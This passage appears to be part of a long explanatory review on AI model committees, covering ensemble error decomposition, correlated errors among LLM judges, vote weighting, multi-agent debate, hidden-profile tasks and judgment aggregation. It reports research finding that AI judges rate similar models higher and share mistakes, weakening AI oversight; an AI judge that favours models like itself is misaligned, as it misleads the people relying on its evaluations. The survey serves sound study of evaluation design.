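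(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)².

When a group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, its squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three models estimate a quantity at 8, 12 and 13, and the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, an average of 5.67. Their average estimate is 11, and their squared distances from it are 9, 1 and 4, which gives a variance of 4.67. The group's squared error is therefore 5.67 − 4.67 = 1.

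A larger spread helps only if the members stay as accurate as before. If the first model had estimated 2 instead of 8, the spread would rise from 4.67 to 24.67, but the average member's squared error would also rise, to 25.67, and the group's squared error would still be 1.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the decomposition to many other ways of scoring estimates. Wood and colleagues also found the trade-off in teams of neural networks that read handwritten digits. The teams of small networks disagreed more, but the teams of larger networks were more accurate because their members were better. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should not try to maximise diversity for its own sake.

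In their theory, the combining formula has to match the score. The linear pool matches squared error, and the geometric pool matches the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, the linear pool still never does worse than its average member, but the size of the gain depends on which answer is true, so it can't be calculated from the forecasts alone.

### Why votes may not

When three models vote on a yes-or-no question and split two to one, their disagreement can make the group more or less accurate than its average member, depending on whether the majority is right. If it is right, the average member's error rate on that question is 1/3 and the group's is 0, so the split lowers the error by 1/3, which researchers call good diversity. If the majority is wrong, the average member's error rate is 2/3 and the group's is 1, so the split raises the error by 1/3, which they call bad diversity.

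The difference can be large. Suppose three models each answer six of ten questions correctly:

| How the models' answers overlap | Questions with a split vote | Questions the majority gets right |
|---|---|---|
| All three always agree | 0 | 6 |
| Two are right whenever they split | 9 | 9 |
| Only one is right whenever they split | 6 | 4 |

Wood and colleagues prove that this dependence on the true answer is unavoidable when answers are scored as right or wrong, whatever rule combines them. A designer therefore cannot tell from disagreement alone whether it helps the ensemble. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) had already compared several measures of diversity with ensemble accuracy, and their results led them to doubt that such measures help in building real ensembles.

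Bad diversity is common among language models. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions and then vote. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about a quarter. Majority voting answered 74.3 per cent of all the questions correctly. Siding with the dissenter on exactly those 175 questions would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

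### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument for diversity is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns teams that search for the best solution to a problem, not averages or votes.

Every possible solution has a value, and one solution is the best. Each solver starts from some solution and moves to one that is at least as good, where it stops. A team works as a relay, with each member starting where the previous one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem assumes that:

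- every solver gets stuck short of the best solution from at least one starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it;
- one solver has the highest average performance, with no ties.

Suppose there are three solutions, A, B and C, worth 60, 90 and 100. Solver 1 can move only from A to B, and solver 2 only from B to C. If every starting point is equally likely, solver 1 averages 93.3 and solver 2 averages 86.7. Two copies of solver 1 still average 93.3, but a team with one of each always reaches C.

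According to the theorem, if a pool of randomly drawn solvers is large enough, a random team of a suitable size will outperform a team of the same size made up of the pool's best individuals. A large random team almost certainly includes every kind of solver needed to reach the best solution. If the pool is much larger still, it contains many copies of the single best solver, so the team of the best consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places.

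Hong and Page also ran a simulation that excluded these copies. They arranged 2,000 random values in a ring, and each solver searched for high values using three step sizes between 1 and 12. Teams of randomly chosen solvers typically found higher values than teams of the individually best solvers, who tended to use similar steps.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in 2014. She argued that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions guarantee that the random team can solve the problem and the team of copies cannot. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used in search algorithms, rather than of diversity.

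In 2017, Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page against Thompson's criticism. Their theorem is useful despite its short proof, because it identifies conditions under which choosing the best individuals is a mistake. But Thompson is right that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, so the theorem cannot show how often real teams meet those assumptions.

Daniel Singer answered the second objection in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He argued that the random draw matters because it produces diverse teams, and that the kind of diversity that helps is coverage, the number of different step sizes the members have between them. This is the more convincing reading of the simulation, since a random draw from identical solvers would bring no benefit.

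In AI committees, the theorem applies when agents take turns improving a draft or a program and can all recognise an improvement. It does not apply to voting, where two mistaken models can outvote the one that has found the right answer.

### Effective votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members make their mistakes independently. One way to measure how far a committee falls short of this is to ask how many independent members would be worth as much. If n members' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single member. For independent members it would be 1/n times. The *effective number of votes* is therefore

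n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This equals n when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. For any positive r, it never exceeds 1/r, however many members the group has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. A hundred models with the same correlation would be worth 2.5 votes.

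The study repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on two other tasks, choosing the better of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench). The last column gives the panel's accuracy in a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
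|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because a designer can identify that judge only with an answer key. The panel's distance from the last column is a more serious failing. On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if the judges were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

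Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.436 between models from the same company and 0.389 between models from different companies. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

The judges' errors are correlated partly because some questions are harder than others. To control for this, the study shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of disagreement between human annotators. The average correlation fell to 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the original correlation. But the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones people disagree on, so this test can't fully separate shared difficulty from shared blind spots. In either case, adding judges to the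 panel does not help on questions that most of them get wrong.

Where the annotators were divided, the models may have shared a reasonable reading of the sentences rather than a mistake. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

### Whether better models share more mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Their largest dataset covers 349 models. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but some apparently unrelated models also agreed more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly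 correlated errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues similarly found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity discounts the agreement that accuracy alone produces, since two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of questions. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so a panel of similar judges may share a bias towards models like themselves.

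When the nine-judge study kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have been equivalent to 2.09, which suggests that the better judges were slightly more alike.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this trend. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two excellent models each make genuine, independent mistakes on 2 per cent of questions. Both models will be marked wrong on about 19 of the faulty questions, where both gave the true answer, and on fewer than one of the others. They will therefore seem to share many of their mistakes. Faulty keys could also have affected *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000 that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On some of these, every model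 chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

The newest models in these studies came out in 2025, so the studies do not show whether the trend has continued. A designer using later models should measure the correlation directly, on questions whose answers have been checked. According to the nine-judge study, the estimate settles after about 200 questions.

### Weighting votes without an answer key

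If some members are more accurate than others, a committee can do better than count their votes equally. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for members whose answers are independent once the truth is given. For a question with K options, a member who is right with probability x should have the weight

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

Under the Optimal Weight rule, three models choosing between two options with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the strongest, and the best group decision is always the strongest model's answer. If the strongest model's accuracy is 0.8 instead, its weight is 1.39 and the other two can outvote it together.

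Finding these accuracies normally requires an answer key, but Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors are independent, the first agrees with the second on 74 per cent of questions and with the third on 66 per cent, and the second and third agree on 62 per cent. Provided the models are better than chance, only one set of accuracies produces these three figures, so one can calculate the accuracies from the rates of agreement.

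Shared mistakes undermine this method. Suppose the second and third models often make the same errors and so agree on 80 per cent of questions instead of 62. The same calculation then gives accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82 for the three models. The best model gets the lowest estimate because the agreement between the other two counts as evidence that they are accurate, even when they agree on a wrong answer.

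Their second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, also needs no answer key. It estimates how many votes each option would get if the other models had answered differently, and picks the option whose actual vote count most exceeds its estimate. In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess at random between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. Because the two reliable models always agree, the rule's estimate is 1.67 votes for the true answer and 2.33 for the false one, so it picks the true answer.

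The gains on real tasks were consistent but small. With four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, using the estimated weights instead of majority voting raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, and from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The best single model scored 73.1 per cent on UltraFeedback and 91.0 per cent on MMLU. The weights helped more on the MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, but accuracy still rose only from 17.2 to 24.8 per cent.

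These results agree with the nine-judge study, in which stable weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Weighting can give the better members more influence, but it cannot produce an answer that hardly any member gave.

He and colleagues looked for evidence outside the votes. They trained a small statistical classifier on records of the debates, such as whether the dissenter held firm and whether the majority offered new arguments. When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 per cent of the time. A language model acting as judge was wrong more often than right when it overturned a majority, possibly because it was prone to the same errors as the debaters.

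### Visible dissent

Even a panel with fully independent errors can present a problem for the person who reads its answers. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often the user will see a divided panel. They count a panel as divided if at least two advisers are on each side. For K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, this happens with probability

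1 − p^(K − 1) · (Kq + p) − q^(K − 1) · (Kp + q).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is wrong and that at most one is right. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the user sees a divided panel in 61 per cent of cases.

As the number of advisers K grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. Which of the two approaches certainty faster depends on whether each adviser's accuracy, p, is above or below 0.8. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, where q = 1 − p, and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like p^K. These rates are equal when 2√(pq) = p, which gives p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at 6 advisers if p is 0.6,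 at 14 if p is 0.7 and at 32 if p is 0.75.

The margin of the vote still indicates how likely the majority is to be right. If p is 0.7, a majority of 14 advisers is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is eight to six. It is therefore reasonable for a user to trust a narrow majority less.

Sasahara and colleagues present only theory, but an experiment on people who consulted several AIs is consistent with their theory. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that people made significantly more accurate decisions after seeing advice from five AIs that split four to one, but did not improve significantly on any task when the AIs split three to two. Confusion may be part of the reason, but a three-to-two majority among independent, equally accurate advisers also provides no more evidence than one adviser's opinion.

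The formula is exact for repeated samples of one model with a fixed prompt, and it gives a baseline for panels of different models. If a panel splits less often than its members' accuracies predict, after allowing for easy and hard questions, its members are probably not independent. The formula cannot show whether the majority is right, because swapping p and q gives the same result.

### Accuracy and consistency

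Disagreement also makes the discursive dilemma possible, since members who always agree never produce contradictory majorities. Suppose both premises in the contract case are true, and each of 41 runs judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7. If the runs always give identical answers, the committee is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time and about liability 49 per cent of the time. If the runs are independent, the majority is right about each premise 99.6 per cent of the time, but the majority judgments on the premises and on liability contradict each other in 54 per cent of cases.

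Partial dependence gives results in between. If all the runs share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, accuracy on each premise falls to 85 per cent and the contradiction rate falls to 27 per cent.

Choosing similar models to avoid contradictions is therefore not worthwhile here, because premise-based voting with independent runs would also avoid them, and its verdict would be correct about 99 per cent of the time. The conflict between accuracy and consistency also weakens as the members improve, because large committees of accurate, independent runs rarely contradict themselves.

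A low rate of contradictions can mean that the members are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. The designer has to test the members on questions with known answers to tell which.

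## Deliberation before voting

List identified a pattern of disagreement that prevents contradictory majority judgments, even when some members disagree about every question. If discussion tends to produce this pattern, a group could talk first, decide each proposition by majority vote, and seldom contradict itself.

### Unidimensional alignment

List calls the pattern *unidimensional alignment*. A profile has it if we can order the members in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The order must be the same for every proposition, but the dividing point can differ.

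In List's example, adapted here to the contract case, five members also judge the legal doctrine itself:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: valid contract | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Q: breach | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| R: liable | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| R if and only if P and Q | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A and E disagree about all four propositions, yet the majority judgments are consistent. They match those of C, the median member.

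To see why this always happens, suppose a group has an odd number of members and the median member accepts a proposition. Those who reject it must all be on the same side of the median member, so everyone on the other side accepts it and forms a majority with the median member. By the same reasoning, a majority rejects whatever the median member rejects. The group's judgment set is therefore the same as the median member's, and it is consistent because that member's judgments are consistent. In a group with an even number of members, a majority accepts whatever the two middle members both accept, and the vote is tied when they disagree.

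The three judges in the original dilemma cannot form such a line. Only judge 3 rejects the contract, only judge 2 rejects the breach, and only judge 1 accepts liability. Whichever judge stands in the middle therefore disagrees with both neighbours on one of the questions.

When every member accepts the doctrine, a profile lacks alignment only if at least one member accepts both premises, at least one accepts only the contract, and at least one accepts only the breach. Five judges can form 1,024 profiles on the court's agenda. Of these, 390 lack alignment, but only 150 produce contradictory majority judgments. Alignment guarantees consistent majority judgments, but as List acknowledges, they can also be consistent without it. In a committee of 41 runs, one unusual run can break the alignment without changing any majority.

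The order of the members can also differ between unrelated subjects. If a report covers a contract dispute and a patent dispute that share no propositions, one order for each dispute is enough.

### Agreement on what a question turns on

Members will line up in this way if they see every question in terms of one underlying issue. Suppose all the evidence in the contract case comes from a single witness, and the judges differ only in how far they trust her. The most trusting judge accepts both premises, a more cautious one accepts only that there was a contract, and the most sceptical accepts neither. If the evidence for the contract is instead a document, and only the breach depends on the witness, the judges can disagree about each separately, and the dilemma becomes possible again.

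In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People agree at a *substantive level* when they hold the same judgments, and at a *meta-level* when they think about an issue in terms of the same dimension, even if they take different positions on it. The judges who differ only about the witness agree at the meta-level. The legislators who want to protect a habitat for different reasons agree about the policy but think about it in terms of different dimensions.

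Meta-level agreement is often the more realistic aim, because people can understand a question the same way and still answer it differently. Moving people closer to the same answer may also help less than expected. List cites work by William Gehrlein, which found that groups with more similar preferences had fewer cyclical majorities, but that the connection was weaker than one might hope.

List's idea extends a result that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948 about rankings. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it. With an odd number of voters, majorities then cannot form a cycle. For discussion to produce single-peaked preferences, it has to do three things:

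- lead people to see the issue in terms of one shared dimension;
- bring them to agree on where each option lies on that dimension;
- lead each person to choose a favourite position and rank the options by their distance from it.

List considers the first of these the hardest. Information may settle where two energy policies lie on a scale from cheap to expensive, but it won't settle whether cost matters more than pollution.

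In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) used this line of thought to reconcile two schools that most scholars had treated as opponents. Social choice theorists had proved that voting cannot always give coherent results, while deliberative democrats hoped public discussion would produce rational decisions. Dryzek and List argue that discussion can promote the conditions under which voting works.

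### Evidence from human discussion

The best evidence comes from deliberative polls. The organisers interview people confidentially, bring them together for a weekend of intensive discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. List reports early results in which preferences were closer to single-peaked after discussion in each of a set of polls on energy in Texas, and at least as close as before in a poll on the monarchy in Australia.

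List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, also found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness. The effect was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and it did not arise merely because people came to share the same views. Perfect alignment may be unnecessary, since studies from 1969 and 1970 that List cites found that majorities are likely to be consistent even if only 75 per cent of people, or fewer, share a dimension.

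These polls measured how people rank options, not whether they accept connected propositions. In 2002, List reported that nobody had tested whether discussion produces unidimensional alignment, or whether realistic groups ever have it on complex questions.

Discussion can also add a dimension to a disagreement. Suppose judge 1 trusts the witness completely, judge 2 believes her about the contract but not the breach, and judge 3 doesn't believe her at all. The majority finds a valid contract, no breach and no liability, which is consistent. During the discussion, someone produces a delivery record that convinces judge 3, but not judge 2, that there was a breach. Judge 3 may now be better informed, but the judges hold the same views as in the original dilemma, and the majority finds a valid contract and a breach but no liability.

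Another worry is conformity, in which members change their minds because of what others think and not because of the reasons others give. Conformity may not make the judgments consistent. If each of the three judges deferred to the majority on every question, all of them would accept that there was a contract and a breach but reject liability, so each judge would hold the inconsistent views that previously appeared only in the majority judgments. List published an impossibility result about how communication transforms judgments in 2011.

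List argues that a voting rule need not work for every profile. Builders in Britain don't make houses strong enough for Californian earthquakes, because such earthquakes are so unlikely there, and majority voting after discussion is similarly defensible where contradictory profiles are rare enough. This argument supports using it in an AI committee only if someone has measured how often those profiles occur after a debate.

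### Whether debate makes agents more accurate

Debate raises the average accuracy of a group of agents only if more of them switch from a wrong answer to a right one than from a right answer to a wrong one. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that the two kinds of switch cancel out on average. It treats an agent's probability of answering correctly as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its current value. Under this assumption, debate alone cannot raise expected accuracy, and the group's advantage over a single agent has to come from the vote.

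When agents copy one another during discussion, their final answer can be less accurate than a vote taken beforehand. Suppose five agents are each right with probability 0.7, independently, and then copy one another at random until they all agree. Their final answer is one agent's first answer, chosen without regard to whether it was right, so it is right with probability 0.7. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right with probability 0.837. If all the agents had instead adopted the majority's answer, the discussion would have been only as accurate as the vote.

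To test the idea, the study ran the next round of a debate five times and compared the agents' average accuracy before and after. The two averages were about equal on a set of formal logic questions for groups of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Results from longer debates fit the idea less well. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic and from 77.4 to 72.9 per cent on school mathematics. It stayed at about 80 per cent on medical questions and rose from 82.3 to 83.4 per cent on common-sense questions. A martingale has no tendency to fall, so these agents may sometimes have abandoned correct answers because of other agents' responses.

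In tests like these, every agent sees the same question, so agents can offer each other arguments but few new facts. Later experiments show that debate can raise expected accuracy when each agent knows something the others don't, although the gain is often very small.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists have studied such situations since 1985 with *hidden profile* tasks. In these tasks, the facts that everyone in the group knows favour a wrong option, but they favour the right one when combined with facts that only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

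In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
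- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. No single fact rules out anything, so an agent can easily fail to see that its own fact matters.

Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent after discussion and 98.1 per cent with all the facts. Li and colleagues chose most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 could usually solve them with all the facts and seldom without. This selection accounts for a gap in accuracy before discussion, but not for the agents' failure to close it by sharing what they knew.

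Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar results for newer models. Groups of four Claude agents discussed choices between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every episode. Most groups did worse than chance because they relied on the shared evidence, which pointed to the wrong option.

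Li and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how GPT-4.1 agents discussed three of the tasks:

| Arrangement | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| No special arrangement | 23.3% |
| All agents told to share their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents told to oppose the others | 49.2% |
| Two of the four told to oppose the others | 34.2% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
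| Every agent discloses all its facts first | 96.7% |

The agents could use the decisive facts once they had them, but those who held these facts often failed to mention them. A summary didn't help, since it could only repeat what someone had already said. One dissenter helped by delaying agreement, but a second made it harder to reach a conclusion. Three tasks are too few for the smaller differences to mean much, but the effect of full disclosure is very large. A designer can ensure full disclosure by having code collect each agent's facts and send them to all the others before the debate starts.

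Discussion improved accuracy on the same three tasks, but only up to a point. The GPT-4.1 agents were right less than 1 per cent of the time before talking, and even the ordinary discussion raised their accuracy by more than 20 points. People improved from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. The agents' accuracy peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3 per cent at 20.

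A check for contradictions would not detect these failures, because a group that never mentions the dam can still hold consistent judgments about the bridge, the hotels and the best place to go.

### Lost facts and conformity

Facts can also drop out of a debate after someone has mentioned them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about an ethical dispute or a news story and assigned it a yes or no position. They recorded which facts still appeared in any agent's answer after each of three rounds. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost up to 72 per cent of the facts that mattered most to the question, and groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost 22 to 38 per cent.

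Much of this loss came from agents reading one another's answers. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of the important facts in a full discussion, compared with 19 per cent when they went through three rounds without seeing each other's answers. These figures may overstate the harm, because a fact can influence an answer that doesn't mention it. But Wan and colleagues also gave groups some uncontroversial ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and the groups got 19.2 per cent of them wrong. The groups could not do better than the single model on these cases, so the result shows that discussion can do harm but not that it usually does.

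The agents' positions also converged. In 59 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could read which answers, the final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that groups drift back to the model's prior opinion, whatever positions the agents started with. This is only moderate evidence, because two unrelated yes-or-no answers would often agree by chance, and the facts may have supported the model's opinion anyway.

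Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Mixing model families preserved more facts. A group with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the important facts in the news stories, whereas a group of three GPT versions kept 36 per cent.

Different models can converge too. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues asked five models from different developers whom a self-driving car should spare in 1,000 unavoidable accidents. The models voted privately and debated whenever they disagreed, for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 364 dilemmas before any debate and on 947 by the end. They finished with nearly identical preferences on almost every moral factor.

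Those preferences were also further from the ones people had expressed in a large online survey. The average gap rose from 0.209 to 0.315, mostly because the models settled on simple rules such as always saving humans over animals. This shows that a unanimous group can hold a more extreme view than its members expressed in their first votes. The wider gap does not prove that the models' judgments got worse, because popular opinion does not determine the correct answer to a moral dilemma.

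### Shared structure or a single view

A group can stop contradicting itself because its members now disagree along one line, or because they no longer disagree at all. Suppose five runs judge the contract case, and their first votes produce a dilemma. Either of two discussions could remove it:

| | Both premises | Contract only | Breach only | Neither | Votes for contract, breach, liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
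| Before discussion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, 3, 2 |
| After discussion X | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| After discussion Y | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 5, 5 |

In discussion X, one run changes its judgment on the breach, and the runs can now be ordered along a line. The committee adopts the median run's judgment that there was a valid contract but no breach, and the vote still shows that the case was close. In discussion Y, all five runs end up accepting liability. If four of them simply copied the fifth, the unanimous vote is no better evidence than one run's judgment, although a user would probably trust it more.

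Agents that have just pooled decisive facts, as in the full-disclosure experiment, ought to agree, so unanimity isn't always a bad sign. To distinguish this kind of agreement from conformity, a designer can give fresh runs the facts and arguments from the debate without saying how anyone voted. If they reach the same verdict, the reasons probably support it. If they divide as the original runs did before the debate, the agreement probably came from the agents' influence on one another.

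A literature search in October 2026 found no study that measures unidimensional alignment among AI agents before and after a debate. The closest is *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026). In 1,980 runs on topics from real citizens' assemblies, groups of five agents rated statements about an issue and ranked the possible policies, then did both again. The agents debated between the two rounds in 1,320 runs, and the other 660 were controls with no debate.

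Flechtner scored the answers with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science. For each pair of agents, it compares how much they agree about the statements with how much they agree about the policies. A group scores well if its agents agree about the policies to the extent that they share reasons. A group can therefore score well without agreeing on a policy, so the index roughly measures List's meta-level agreement.

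Debate raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. Among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it raised the index by only about 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero. The agents' largest gain was on a local question about a bridge, and their index fell on contested subjects such as begging. By an automated measure, the agents argued about as respectfully as people do and gave about as much justification, so the weak result was not apparent from the quality of the conversation.

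The agents also started with only about a third as much diversity of opinion as the human groups. During the debates, people's views moved closer together but the agents' views spread out slightly, so conformity cannot explain the agents' small gains. A more likely reason is that the agents had few real differences to work through. In a pilot with 60 debates, Flechtner gave the agents profiles based on real participants. This made the groups more diverse than the human ones, but the index still did not rise.

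The index does not show whether the agents can stand in a line. A program could test that from the agents' full judgment sets before and after a debate. For five agents it would need to try only 60 orders, because reversing an order makes no difference. For a larger committee, it could report the largest share of agents that fit into one line. On the court's agenda, this means leaving out the smallest of three groups: those that accept both premises, only the contract, or only the breach. If 14 of 41 runs accept both premises, 11 only the contract, 14 only the breach and two neither, the share is 30 out of 41, or 73 per cent. A rise in that share after a debate means that the discussion has given the disagreement a structure if several different judgment sets remain, or that the agents have converged on a single view if only one is left.

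## Control of the agenda and strategic members

Under a sequential rule, the chair in the contract case can choose the verdict by deciding whether the court votes first on the premises or on liability. A judge can also change the verdict by voting falsely. Under premise-based voting, if judge 2 honestly votes for the contract premise, the court finds the defendant liable, which judge 2 thinks is wrong. If judge 2 votes against that premise instead, only judge 1 supports it, and the court finds the defendant not liable. Judge 3 could get the same result by voting falsely against the breach premise.

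### The order of the questions

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, sets out when the order in which propositions are considered affects the outcome. The model covers any person or group that considers propositions one at a time and follows its initial view on each unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer.

In *strong path-dependence*, two orders lead to opposite judgments on some proposition, as they do for the three judges. List proves that this happens if and only if the agent's initial views contradict one another. In the weaker form, the initial views are consistent but leave out something that follows from them. Suppose nine judges require seven votes for any finding. Five accept both premises, two accept only the contract and two accept only the breach, so each premise gets seven votes and liability gets five. The court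 must find the defendant liable if it starts with the premises, but if it starts with liability, it leaves that question open.

A group can run into either form of path-dependence even when all its members are perfectly rational, though a perfectly rational individual never does. List proves that a group cannot entirely avoid path-dependence if it decides in this way, accepts every profile, treats its members equally and always reaches a complete set of judgments.

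This result lets the designer of an AI committee check whether the order of questions matters without trying every order, of which there are about 2.4 quintillion for twenty questions. If an odd number of runs votes on every question and the majority judgments are consistent, every order leads to the same findings. If the majority judgments are inconsistent, at least two orders lead to opposite findings.

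*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same model to framing effects, in which an agent's choices change with how the problem is presented. A single language model might deny liability when asked about it directly, but affirm it when asked about the contract and the breach first. The order of questions within a prompt can therefore alter each member's judgments before the committee votes.

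### The choice of questions

A chair can also change which questions the group considers. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. He replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would make prices rise. Different majorities say yes to each, and together their answers imply that prices will rise.

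Dietrich defines three degrees of protection against this. The most basic requires that the group's judgment on a question not depend on which other questions are on the agenda. The distance-based rule, which left the three judges' case tied, lacks this protection. If the chair adds a reworded version of the liability question, each disagreement about liability counts twice, and the group judges the defendant not liable. If the chair instead adds reworded versions of the contract and breach questions, the group judges the defendant liable.

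Full protection would have stopped the bank's chair, but basic protection would not, because the question about inflation was no longer on the agenda. Full protection also covers judgments that the group's findings only imply. But Dietrich proves that, on any agenda with more than one question, only dictatorships and rules that ignore all the members' votes can provide full protection.

*Focal* protection covers only judgments, stated or implied, that every member shares. If a rule follows the members whenever they agree on everything, it has focal protection exactly when it always adopts some member's complete judgment set. The average-voter rule does this, so it could never impose the pay sacrifice that every employee rejects in List and Pettit's example, whereas a vote on the three premises does impose it. Rewording or adding questions can still change which member's answers the average-voter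 rule adopts.

On almost every agenda, only dictatorships provide both basic and focal protection, again assuming that the rule follows complete agreement. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and agendas whose propositions form a single scale, such as whether an essay deserves at least a pass, at least a merit, or a distinction.

### False votes on the premises

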